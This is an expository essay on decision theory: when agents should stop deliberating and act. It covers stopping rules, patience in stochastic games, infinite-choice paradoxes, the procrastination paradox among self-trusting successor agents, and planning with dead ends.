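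The formula simplifies by setting the chance of error at 1 before any checking. An agent that starts with a 5% chance of error should still stop checking at 0.2%, but will reach it after 6.4 periods. If the chance of error is already below 0.2%, the agent should act at once. Brown (2011), in *ECE531 Lecture 12*, lists three situations in which deciding without any observations may be best: observations are very expensive (a high c in the formula), they are very noisy (a low I), or the agent is already almost sure (a low initial chance of error).

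The calculation also treats the time needed as fixed, but in Wald's test it depends on the evidence observed. An agent using the test should therefore stop when it reaches 99.8% confidence, even if that happens well before or after 12.4 periods.

A mistake by the rescue team would mean losing the crew, and each hour of delay adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of losing them. If studying maps and radio reports halves the remaining risk of failure every ten minutes, the team should keep checking until that risk falls from 5% to about 0.5%, which takes 34 minutes. Including the risk from the delay, the chance of a rescue rises from 95% to 98.4%.

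### When to check until certain

If waiting loses nothing, c is zero, and the best chance of error to have left when the agent stops checking is also zero. Good's theorem implies that the agent then has no reason to stop while it can still learn something useful.

A single conclusive test can also make certainty worth the delay. In the example with L = 1,000, an agent at 99.8% confidence still expects to lose 2 from a possible mistake, so it should run a conclusive test that takes less than two periods. If a ten-period conclusive test is available from the start, running it means a total loss of 10, compared with an expected total loss of 14.4 from gathering evidence gradually.

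Gradual evidence may also stop helping before the agent reaches its target. If every map of the area is copied from the same outdated survey, comparing more maps won't reveal the survey's mistakes. The chance of error then levels off above zero, and the agent should either act on what it knows or look for another kind of evidence.

The formula also assumes that every unit of delay is equally harmful. If delay is harmless until a fixed deadline, the agent can keep checking until just before it.

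### Computing while a patient gets worse

Working out what the available evidence implies also takes time. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first presented in 1991) describes Protos, a medical program that weighs the benefit of further computation against the harm of delaying treatment.

Protos calculates an upper and a lower bound on the probability of a diagnosis, and the bounds move closer together as it computes. It compares them with the probability above which treatment is the better choice. This threshold can change with time, since late treatment may do less good. Before each further step, Protos estimates the *expected value of computation*, which is the expected benefit of tighter bounds minus the loss from the delay. It stops when this estimate is zero or negative.

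In one case, a patient had either a life-threatening respiratory problem, which required dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation, although its bounds did not yet prove this was the better choice. A complete analysis would have led to the same recommendation, but Horvitz and Rutledge note that the two don't always agree when Protos stops early.

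In a less urgent version of the case, Protos continued for 40 seconds. By then the upper bound had fallen below the threshold, which proved that withholding the treatment was better. The exact probability of the severe problem was still unknown, but further computation could not have changed the recommendation. An agent can therefore be certain which action is best, given its model, before it is certain of the facts.

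Another patient had either congestive heart failure or a dangerously low blood volume. The usual treatment for each condition can kill a patient who has the other. After 115 seconds, Protos had proved that treating for heart failure was the better choice and recommended it. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the patient's blood pressure in the model, the value of correct treatment declined eight times as fast, and Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, without a proof. With the rates of decline measured per second, waiting 115 seconds would reduce the treatment's value by about 11% at the original rate and 60% at the faster one.

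Horvitz and Rutledge found that greater urgency doesn't always mean less computation. In some cases, a faster decline made Protos continue for longer, because the threshold moved along with the bounds and stayed between them. They also found that looking only one step ahead could mislead the program, because each further step could seem worthwhile while the patient's prospects kept getting worse.

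The cases were simplified, and Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the medical judgements about how harmful delay would be. Other algorithms could have solved the same problems exactly in less time than Protos's method needed for a complete analysis. The results illustrate how the best stopping time depends on urgency, but they are not evidence that Protos would help real patients.

### Acting before a proof is finished

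A proof, for example, provides certainty once it is complete, but an agent may have to act before then. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, a 1995 paper by Horvitz and Klein (2013), shows how to use an unfinished search for a proof to estimate the probability that a claim is true.

Their theorem prover takes some premises and a conclusion, and searches for a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It stops if it finds one. If it searches every possibility without finding one, it has proved that the conclusion follows from the premises. The longer it searches without finding one, the more likely it is that the conclusion follows.

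Let p be the probability of the claim before the search, and q the probability that the search would get this far without finding a counterexample if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim is now

p / (p + q(1 − p)).

Horvitz and Klein ran the prover on 750 randomly generated problems, in 30% of which the claim was true. For 20% of the false claims, the prover searched 40% of the possibilities without finding a counterexample. If it gets that far without finding one, the probability that the claim is true therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.68. With a method that sorted the problem before the search, only 8% of false claims survived to that point, and the probability rose to 0.84.

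Whether a probability of 0.68 is enough to act on depends on the stakes. If acting gains 1 when the claim is true and loses 1 when it is false, and doing nothing gains 0, then acting is better whenever the probability is above one half. At 0.68, acting has an expected value of 0.36. Finishing the proof first would raise this to 0.68, because the agent would act only if the claim were true, so finishing is worthwhile if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 0.32. Horvitz and Klein's method also includes the option of stopping part-way through the remaining search, because a counterexample might turn up early.

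The estimate requires a search of known size and a record of similar problems. Both were available for these random problems in propositional logic, which has a finite number of cases to check. In richer logics the number of possibilities can grow during the search, which makes it hard to say what fraction of the work is done.

### Checking while acting

The rescue team can leave before it finishes checking. If two roads to the crew share their first 20 kilometres, the team can drive that stretch while someone at base finds out which road is open. The check then causes no delay unless the team reaches the fork without an answer.

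*Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*, a 2025 conference paper by Coles, Karpas and colleagues, applies this idea to automated planning. Their example is a system that must deliver a package by train before 3 p.m. If the system works out the whole route before sending the package, it may miss the train it needs. Their planner can start an action while still searching for the rest of the plan. It divides its search between finding a complete plan quickly and learning which first actions would leave enough time to reach the goal.

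They tested the planner on 100 simulated factory scenarios, with one, two or three robots and eight different computing speeds, making 800 runs for each number of robots. For comparison, they took the better of two planners that finished planning before acting. The results for one setting of the new planner were:

| Number of robots | Runs solved by planning first | Runs solved by planning while acting |
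|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 593 |
| 2 | 108 | 267 |
| 3 | 25 | 112 |

Acting early helped most when there were more robots and so far more possible plans to consider. But with one robot and one of the slower computing speeds, planning while acting solved only 30 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 85 for planning first. Coles and colleagues warn that an early action may be irreversible and can make the goal impossible to reach.

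In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) study an agent that has to move to collect a reward. One reward has a known value, and the agent can learn the value of the other only through noisy observations. Delaying is often best when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and waiting has little downside. If observations are clearer at close range, the agent's best move may be to approach the uncertain reward even while it still expects the other to be more valuable.

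In their model, the benefit of another observation after the first j is at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The benefit reaches this limit when the two rewards look equally good. With σ = 0.5, a second observation is worth at most 0.14 and a ninth at most 0.024. Wang and colleagues prove that, if waiting for an observation costs more than the trip to either reward could cost, the agent can ignore all observations after a certain number. In their example, waiting costs 0.05, the trip costs at most about 0.025, and the agent never needs more than eight observations.

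### Choices that cannot be undone

If an action is easy to reverse, the agent can take it now and change course later. An irreversible action removes that option, and a simple estimate of the action's expected return leaves out this loss. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about developing wild land. Someone who preserves a valley this year can still develop it next year, but may never be able to restore it after developing it. Anyone who expects to learn more about the valley's value should count the loss of that choice against developing it now, even if they are neutral about risk.

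For instance, suppose a dam costs 100 to build and is equally likely to be worth 160 or 60. Building it now has an expected return of 110 − 100, or 10. If the owners will learn the dam's value in a year, they can wait and build it only if it is worth 160. Waiting gives them a half chance of gaining 60, for an expected return of 30. If a year's delay reduces that return by 10%, it is still worth 27, so waiting is better even though building now would be profitable on average.

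The result changes if the owners can undo the project and recover their money. They could then build now and take back their 100 if the dam proved to be worth 60. The expected return would also be 30, without the delay, so they should build at once.

In 1986, Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analysed irreversible investments in projects whose values fluctuate continuously. They treated the opportunity to invest as an option that the investor gives up by investing. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until a project's benefits are about twice its cost. An investor can therefore do better by waiting even when a project's benefits already exceed its cost by 20%.

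This reasoning has less force when success is nearly certain, because waiting prevents fewer failures. Suppose an action gains G with probability p and otherwise loses D, and the agent can wait to learn which will happen. Waiting avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)D. If delay reduces the value of success by 10%, it also reduces the expected gain by 0.1pG. At a 95% chance of success, waiting is better only if a failure would lose more than 1.9 times what a success would gain. At 99%, the loss would have to be more than 9.9 times the gain.

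Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting also depends on the choice still being available later. The valley will still be there next year, but the stranded crew may die within hours, and their deaths would be as irreversible as a failed rescue. In such cases, the agent has to weigh the options it would lose by waiting against those it would lose by acting.

### Looking for better options

All these calculations start from a list of the agent's options. Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, objects that Bayesian decision theory treats these options as given, and so leaves out features of the situation that affect whether the decision was good. He argues that a theory can include these features and still be recognisably Bayesian.

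In Good's theorem, the agent has the same options before and after the observation. Deliberating longer can also be valuable because it can add an option. The rescue team, for example, may have good estimates for driving and for waiting, but may not have thought of asking a nearby ski resort for a tracked vehicle.

If the team knew its chance of finding a better option, it could treat the search like any other check. Suppose ten minutes of thought has a 20% chance of producing a plan that is certain to work. The delay lowers the crew's chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points, but the overall chance of a rescue still rises from 95% to 95.7%. However, the team may have little basis for the 20% figure, because it doesn't know what it has failed to think of.

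Estimating the value of further thought also takes time, and the agent could then ask whether that estimate is worth making. It has to end this regress somewhere, perhaps by *satisficing*, which means taking an option that is good enough. Protos ends it by making a quick approximate estimate, and counts the time this takes as part of the delay. Horvitz and Rutledge chose an approximation because an exact calculation could take a significant fraction of the time needed to solve the medical problem itself.

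## What if certainty can be approached but never reached?

An agent that loses nothing by waiting should keep improving its chance of success. If it can always improve that chance but never bring it to 1, it will never act. De Alfaro and colleagues give an example in a second snowball game, hide-or-run.

A player hiding behind a small hill wants to get home. An opponent has a single snowball. In each round the player hides or runs, and at the same moment the opponent waits or throws.

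| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Player runs** | Player gets home | Snowball hits, and player loses |
| **Player hides** | Another round follows | Snowball misses, and player can safely go home |

Suppose the player runs with probability p in each round. A throw in the first round hits with probability p, and a throw in a later round k hits with a lower probability, p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, because the player may already be home. The player therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − p, whatever the opponent does. But if the opponent never throws, the player takes 1/p rounds on average to get home.

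A 95% guarantee can therefore take 20 rounds on average, a 99% guarantee 100 rounds, and a 99.9% guarantee 1,000. Each tenfold cut in the chance of error makes the wait here ten times as long, whereas in Wald's test each such cut added roughly the same amount of time.

No strategy succeeds with probability 1. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) explains that an opponent can wait for ever against a player who always hides. If the player has any chance of running in some round, the opponent can throw in that round and may hit. Success is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure. Lowering p, the chance of running in each round, improves the player's guarantee as long as p stays above zero, but at zero the player never runs and has no guarantee.

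### A best strategy for an impatient player

A discount factor gives the player a reason to stop reducing p. Let getting home in the current round be worth 1, and let each round of delay multiply that value by γ. Let v be the value of the game under the best strategy.

If the opponent throws, the player is safe with probability 1 − p and gets home one round later, which is worth γ(1 − p) on average. If the opponent waits, the player either gets home now or faces the same choice in the next round, which is worth p + γ(1 − p)v. Running more often lowers the first amount and raises the second. The player wants the smaller of the two to be as large as possible, and so makes them equal:

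v = γ(1 − p) = p + γ(1 − p)v.

Eliminating p gives

v² − (1 + 1/γ)v + 1 = 0.

With γ = 0.99, v is about 0.904 and p is about 8.6%. The opponent's best strategy is to throw 9.6% of the time. If both play this way, the game lasts 5.8 rounds on average, and the player gets home about 95% of the time.

| Discount factor per round | Chance of running in each round | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20.3% | 0.718 |
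| 0.99 | 8.6% | 0.904 |
| 0.999 | 3.0% | 0.969 |
| 0.9999 | 1.0% | 0.990 |

When γ is close to 1, the best p is close to the square root of 1 − γ. The player risks losing p if the opponent throws at once, and loses about (1 − γ)/p through delay if the opponent never throws. These losses are equal when p² = 1 − γ. A player who becomes a hundred times more patient should therefore take about a tenth of the risk.

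The exact figures depend on when the player gets home after a miss. In Kiefer and colleagues' version, a miss brings the player home immediately. With the same discount factor, the best p is then 1/11 and the game is worth 10/11.

### Seven terraces of Purgatory

In *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen link several games of this kind together. Dante starts on the lowest of seven terraces in Purgatory. Each day Lucifer hides a penny, and Dante guesses whether it shows heads or tails. A correct guess takes him up one terrace, or from the seventh terrace to Paradise. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace, but if he wrongly guesses tails, he loses Paradise for ever.

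Guessing tails is like running from behind the hill. It is the only guess that can ruin Dante, but if he never guesses tails, Lucifer can keep him in Purgatory indefinitely.

Hansen and colleagues give a strategy that reaches Paradise with probability at least 1 − ε, for any ε above zero. For a guarantee of 3/4, their formula gives these chances of guessing tails:

| Terrace | Chance of guessing tails |
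|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 5 |
| 6 | 1 in 17 |
| 5 | 1 in 257 |
| 4 | 1 in 65,537 |
| 3 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

To see why the chances shrink so fast, suppose Lucifer shows heads on the first terrace and tails on all the others. Dante can then reach Paradise only by guessing tails on six terraces in a row. Every other attempt sends him back to the first terrace, where guessing tails ruins him. With the strategy in the table, he is three times as likely to guess tails six times in a row as to guess tails once on the first terrace, so he succeeds three times out of four. The same reasoning applies to the second terrace and the five above it, and so on up, so each chance is roughly the square of the one above.

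Everett's word for what Dante needs is *patience*, which means one divided by the smallest non-zero probability with which a strategy plays any move. Hansen and colleagues prove that a strategy for n terraces whose chance of failure is at most ε, where ε is below one half, needs a patience of at least

((1 − ε)/ε²)^(2ⁿ⁻²).

The bound is doubly exponential because n appears in an exponent of an exponent. For a 3/4 guarantee, it is 12 with two terraces, and each further terrace squares it, giving 144 with three, 20,736 with four and about 3.4 × 10³⁴ with seven. Weaker guarantees need far less patience. By a companion bound, a guarantee of one half on seven terraces needs a patience of at least 65,536, and a guarantee of one eighth needs at least 16.

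High patience means a long game. If the game were short compared with the patience, Dante's rarest moves would hardly ever occur, so he could drop them and lose almost nothing. But the bound shows that no strategy without them gives the guarantee. Hansen and colleagues conclude from this that any strategy with a 3/4 guarantee lets Lucifer prolong the game to an expected length of roughly 10²⁵ years, while the universe is little more than 10¹⁰ years old. Adapting to Lucifer's moves doesn't solve the problem, because the same bound covers strategies that do this.

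*Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Safety Games* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2017) shows that the worst-case patience in finite games of this type is doubly exponential for either player. It also shows that patience can be exponential in the number of available moves even when only one position lets play continue.

As a practical alternative, Hansen and colleagues suggest that Dante guess by tossing a fair coin. This gives him at least a 1 in 128 chance of reaching Paradise within a week. Discounting makes it possible to find something better. Let V be the value of starting on the first terrace, and vᵢ the value of standing on terrace i. The best Dante can secure satisfies

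vᵢ = γvᵢ₊₁² / (2vᵢ₊₁ − V),

with v₁ = V and Paradise worth 1. If Paradise loses 1% of its value for each day of delay, V is about 0.032, more than four times the value of tossing a coin for a week. Dante should then guess tails about 9% of the time on the first terrace and 49% on the last. Even if the loss is only a millionth a day, or about 0.04% a year, V is only about 0.10. A guarantee of 3/4 exists, but it is worth having only to someone who barely minds delay at all.

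### Waits that always pay

An agent can face the same difficulty without an opponent. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reproduces a 1983 passage in which the philosopher John Pollock describes a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Unlike ordinary wine, which eventually goes bad, it keeps improving forever. Whenever you drink it, you would have done better to wait, but if you always wait, you never drink it.

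A button that gives t units if the agent presses it at time t has the same structure. Waiting one more step always adds a unit, so there is no best time to press it. An agent that compares pressing with waiting at each step, and values waiting by what it could still gain, will wait forever and receive nothing.

The agent can't solve this just by predicting its own behaviour. It should wait now if it expects to press at the next step, but press now if it expects never to press. Any rule that prescribes the same action at every step therefore gives the agent a reason to do the opposite.

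Randomising doesn't produce a best plan either. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and presses at the first heads. It will press eventually with probability 1, and its expected payoff is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Yet half the time it receives only 2 units, and it would do better in every case by pressing one step later than the coin indicates.

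Sometimes waiting looks worthwhile at every step even though it is risky. Suppose an agent has 1 unit and may toss a coin as often as it likes. Heads triples its holding, and tails leaves it with nothing. Each toss multiplies the expected holding by 1.5, so an agent that always prefers the higher expectation keeps tossing. After ten tosses its expected holding is about 58 units, but it has a 99.9% chance of having nothing. If it never stops, it loses everything with probability 1.

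*When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman, 1995) raises the difficulty for people who want to do as much good as possible. If a trust's money could do more good the longer it stays invested, its trustees would never have a best year to spend it, yet never spending it would do no good at all.

### The procrastination paradox

Waiting increases the reward in the button problem but doesn't change it in the procrastination paradox, where the agents fail because each leaves the task to the next. The paradox arose in research on AI systems that build their own successors. Designers of these systems want each version to trust the next, more capable one without having to predict everything it will do.

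Suppose there is one agent for each step of an endless sequence. Each can press a button or leave it alone, and each receives 1 unit if it or any later agent presses. An agent might reason as follows:

1. My rule is to leave the button alone if I can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise to press it myself.
2. The next agent follows the same rule. It will therefore either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will.
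3. I trust the next agent's proofs, so whatever it proves is true.
4. Either way, the next agent or a later one will press the button.
5. I now have the proof that my rule asks for, so I leave the button alone.

Every agent can reason this way, so nobody presses and nobody receives anything. The argument resembles a mathematical induction without a base case. Each agent's conclusion is correct if the next agent's is, but no agent's conclusion rests on anyone actually pressing. This problem doesn't arise with ten agents. The tenth presses because it has no successor to rely on, so the other nine are right not to press.

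Step 3 is also harder to justify than it looks. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) traces the difficulty to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. For any statement A, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this system proves A, then A is true" only if it can already prove A. An agent therefore can't establish in general that another agent using the same system is reliable.

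That protects the agent from the paradox but leaves it with too little trust. Weaver describes a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a certain statement. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement. The machine can now conclude that a proof exists, but not that the statement is true. It has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it can already predict the result. Weaver credits this observation to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who studied such machines.

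One way around Löb's theorem is to give each agent its own proof system, which assumes that whatever the next agent's system proves is true but doesn't assume this about itself. If the sequence of agents never ends, step 3 is valid for every agent, and they all prove that someone will press the button. Such systems can be free of contradictions and still prove something false.

Designers therefore have to avoid both too little trust and too much. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a workshop on the subject, compares several designs. An agent using one of them, Marcello's Waterfall, trusts its successors and falls into the paradox. Two others, the consistency waterfall and model polymorphism, avoid both problems. An agent using model polymorphism trusts copies of itself about future decisions but not about the decision it faces now, so it can't save effort by imitating a copy that has already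 worked through the same decision. A comment below the summary defends this kind of restriction, arguing that for every decision, some version of the agent should have done the checking itself.

Weaver considers letting the machine act on a proof that a statement is provable, just as it would act on a proof of the statement. This handles the case of the assistant, but not a case in which the machine has proved only that the statement is either true or provable. He proposes adding the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect justification. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, but has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. It can therefore endorse its own reasoning without the step that Löb's theorem rules out.

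### The paradox with probabilities

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below a threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid contradicting itself.

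Let aᵢ be the probability that agent i presses the button, and bᵢ the probability that agent i or a later agent presses it. The oracle's answers must satisfy

bᵢ = 1 − (1 − aᵢ)(1 − bᵢ₊₁).

Agent i has to press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may do either if bᵢ₊₁ equals 1.

If bᵢ were below 1 for some agent i, then by the equation bᵢ₊₁ would be below 1 too, so agent i would have to press. But then bᵢ would be 1, which is a contradiction. Every bᵢ must therefore equal 1, and every agent is free to press or not.

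If no agent presses, every aᵢ is zero and the equation still holds, because both sides equal 1. The oracle can thus report that someone will certainly press the button and that each agent certainly won't. The equation also allows answers in which some agent presses, so these agents may procrastinate forever but don't have to.

Discounting supplies what the equation lacks. Let Vᵢ be the value the agents assign to the situation at step i, and suppose that each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. If nobody presses, then

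Vᵢ = γVᵢ₊₁.

With γ = 1, a value of 1 at every step satisfies this equation, even though the reward never arrives. With γ = 0.99, Vᵢ is at most 0.99ᵏ for every k, because no later value can exceed 1, so Vᵢ must be zero. Pressing now is worth 1, so the agent presses.

A 1% chance at each step that the button will stop working has the same effect. A risk like this also explains why the rescue team is unlikely to fall into the paradox. Each time one shift leaves the rescue to the next, the crew faces another 2% risk of dying, so a shift has no reason to wait even if the next one is perfectly reliable.

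No real sequence of agents is infinite, so a theory of rational choice may not need to handle this case. One reason to take it seriously is that people see immediately that somebody has to press the button. A formal account of trust that misses this may also give bad advice about long finite sequences, particularly if no agent knows whether it is the last.

### Good choices that add up to disaster

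In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne study several cases in which an agent makes infinitely many choices. In one, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. She cares more about staying in the Garden than about any amount of apple.

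Satan asks Eve to consider the first piece on its own. If she is going to take finitely many others, taking this one gives her more apple at no risk. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra piece. Either way, she should take it. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and loses the Garden.

If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, Satan's argument fails, though it resembles a sound argument about finite choices. Suppose you are choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green trousers go better with everything than your other trousers do. Some outfit must be best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise you could improve it by swapping them in. But Eve has no best set of pieces. She can improve any finite set by adding another piece, so improving her choice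 one piece at a time need not lead to a good outcome.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes a general pattern in which the choices in a sequence get better and better but converge on one that is much worse than the trend suggests. Another of Arntzenius and colleagues' cases shows this with money. A bank repeatedly offers a man ten numbered roubles, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. The offers come faster and faster, so that he accepts infinitely many offers within an hour. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, but at the end of the hour he has none, because he has burned every rouble he was given.

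In a third case, a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven. Each evening in Hell he receives the same offer, and accepting it postpones any days in Heaven he has earned. He always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that he judges each offer by itself and ignores which later offers he will accept.

Discounting helps this man. Suppose a day in Hell is as bad as a day in Heaven is good, and each day of delay multiplies both values by 0.99. If he accepts n offers and then stops, his total is

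(2 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.99³ⁿ − 1) / (1 − 0.99).

This is highest at n = 20, so he should spend 20 days in Hell followed by 40 in Heaven, which is worth about as much to him as nine days in Heaven starting immediately.

### Binding oneself

Eve's position changes if she decides about the pieces one after another. If she can *bind* herself, meaning commit irrevocably at the start, she can take, say, the first million pieces and no more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. Even after the first million, she will have a good reason to take one more.

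Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so the best advice about piece 37 is to take it. If the advisers think alike, refusing one piece would be evidence that the others will be refused too. Arntzenius and colleagues don't count this as a reason to refuse, because they judge a choice's rationality by what it causes, not by what it indicates. On their view, Eve's problem is that she can't bind herself, which isn't a failure of rationality.

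Binding helps Eve only if it is extremely reliable. Suppose she resolves to refuse every further piece, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each offer. Over infinitely many offers, she will with probability 1 slip infinitely often and lose the Garden.

A weaker ability is sometimes enough. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he never has a reason to prefer "1" and may never say it. If forming an intention at the start would make him more likely to say "1" infinitely often, Arntzenius and colleagues think he would be irrational not to form it.

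In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects their defence of standard decision theory. He argues that an Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacks, so her success doesn't excuse a theory that leads the original Eve to disaster. Standard theory could be excused if every theory led the original Eve to disaster, but Meacham constructs one that doesn't. Under his theory, an agent chooses a complete strategy using the probabilities and values she had at the beginning, then performs whatever act that strategy prescribes. Eve can do this without being able to bind herself.

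Meacham values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10. Eve gets −9 if she takes every piece, 0 if she takes none, and about 0.999 if she takes the first ten. There is still no best strategy, so Meacham allows any choice that comes within some tiny distance of the upper limit of 1.

His rule permits Eve to stop without requiring her to stop at any particular piece. Meacham notes that the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require her to stop at a certain piece if she has planned to.

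Meacham's objection convincingly answers the claim that only binding could save Eve. It doesn't show that his own rule is right, since Eve, after taking the first ten pieces, can still see that an eleventh would do her no harm. She has to refuse it for the sake of a plan, and the two sides disagree about whether that is rational.

### Which remedy solves which case

An agent that commits to a policy at the start can rule out waiting forever, but there may still be no best policy. Adding a deadline or discounting can create one, because either changes the problem.

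| Case | Choosing a policy at the start | Stopping after n steps | Discount factor of 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-or-run | No best policy | Succeed with probability n/(n + 1) | Run 8.6% of the time |
| Button worth t | Any finite time beats never pressing, but none is best | Press at step n | Press at step 99 or 100 |
| Procrastination paradox | First agent presses | Last agent presses | First agent presses |
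| Satan's apple | Any finite number beats taking all, but none is best | Take all n pieces | No help |

The result for hide-or-run assumes that the player succeeds if the snowball misses. With a deadline of n rounds, the player can pick a number from 1 to n + 1 at random and run in that round, or stay hidden throughout if the number is n + 1. The player then fails with probability at most 1/(n + 1), whether the opponent throws in a particular round or never throws. The player can therefore guarantee a 95% chance of success with a deadline of 19 rounds, and 99% with 99 rounds. The opponent can prevent the player from doing better by choosing when to throw at random in the same way.

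Discounting makes pressing the button at time t worth 0.99ᵗ × t units, which peaks at about 36.6. But discounting works only if the reward eventually grows more slowly than the discount reduces it. If the button gave 2ᵗ units, each step of waiting would multiply the discounted value by 1.98, and the agent would again have no best time to press. Discounting also doesn't help Eve, because her offers can all arrive within two minutes.

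Deadlines and discount factors are reasonable remedies when they describe the agent's situation. Someone deciding when to drink a bottle of wine has reason to discount later dates, because the bottle may break, and has a deadline, because they will die. If neither the deadline nor the discount reflects anything the agent faces or cares about, adopting one only hides an arbitrary choice. An agent that picks step 1,000 as its deadline could have picked step 2,000 and received twice as much.

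Bounded utility, which puts an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, reduces how much an agent can lose by choosing an arbitrary time to stop. Suppose pressing the button at step t gives a utility of 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. An agent that presses at step 10 gets more than 0.999, so waiting longer would gain it less than 0.001. If the utility is t instead, there is no upper limit for any stopping time to come close to. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point about choosing how long to live. Someone whose utility has an upper limit can pick a very large number of years, but that advice doesn't work if utility keeps rising in proportion to length of life.

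A limit on utility doesn't stop an agent from waiting forever, since each further step still adds something. It doesn't help Eve either, because the whole apple is worth only 1. It does block another of Arntzenius and colleagues' cases, in which Bill Gates bets on when a coin will first land tails. The second bet loses $4 if the first tails comes on toss one and wins $9 if it comes on toss two. The third loses $10 if it comes on toss two and wins $21 if it comes on toss three. Each bet is favourable on average, but anyone who accepts them all is certain to lose a dollar. The stakes roughly double each time, so if there is a limit to how much money can matter to Gates, he will eventually decline the next bet.

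## How do planning algorithms trade success against time and cost?

A planning program must choose an action for every situation that might arise, so it needs a general rule for comparing a policy that may fail with one that takes longer or costs more. Many such programs represent the problem as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In the goal-directed version, every action has a cost, such as time or fuel, and the process ends when the agent reaches a goal.

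The standard method is to look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, assuming that the agent can reach the goal with probability 1 from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, object that this assumption excludes *dead ends*, states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. For example, a robot may fall down a flight of stairs and be unable to continue.

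### Why minimum expected cost breaks down

Suppose each step costs 1. Plan A takes two steps and has a 95% chance of reaching the goal and a 5% chance of leaving the agent in a dead end. Plan B always reaches the goal but takes 100 steps.

If each step after a failure keeps adding to the cost, plan A has an infinite expected cost because it has a 5% chance of failing. The agent should then choose B, even if B takes a million steps. When every plan has some risk of failure, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs can't separate a 5% risk from a 50% risk.

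Suppose instead that the agent incurs no cost after a failure. Plan A now costs 2, but a plan that enters a dead end in one step costs only 1, so it looks even better. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports this fault in an early version of its experiments. One planning method led the agent toward the failure state because untried actions appeared to have low costs and failure had no future cost. A penalty for dead ends removed the fault. According to the paper, it is safer still to leave the failure state out of the map the route-finder searches, so that no planned route can include a crash.

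### Putting probability first

One remedy is to ignore cost and look for the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Researchers call this MAXPROB, and it favours plan B. But it gives no reason to prefer a quick policy to a slow one with the same chance of success.

*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Storm, a widely used program for analysing such problems, found a policy with the best possible chance of success, but it took 345 steps on average. Another policy had the same chance of success and averaged 34 steps.

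The natural fix is to compare the costs of policies that are equally likely to succeed. An algorithm can first discard every action that would lower the best possible chance of success, then minimise cost among the remaining actions.

The second stage needs a convention for counting the cost of failed attempts. Suppose two plans both succeed 95% of the time. One costs 10 when it succeeds and 2 when it fails, and the other costs 9 when it succeeds and 500 when it fails. If only successful attempts count, the second plan has the lower average cost. If failures count too, the first plan averages 9.6 and the second 33.6. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) describe both conventions in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*. In the one that counts failures, cost stops accumulating when the goal becomes unreachable.

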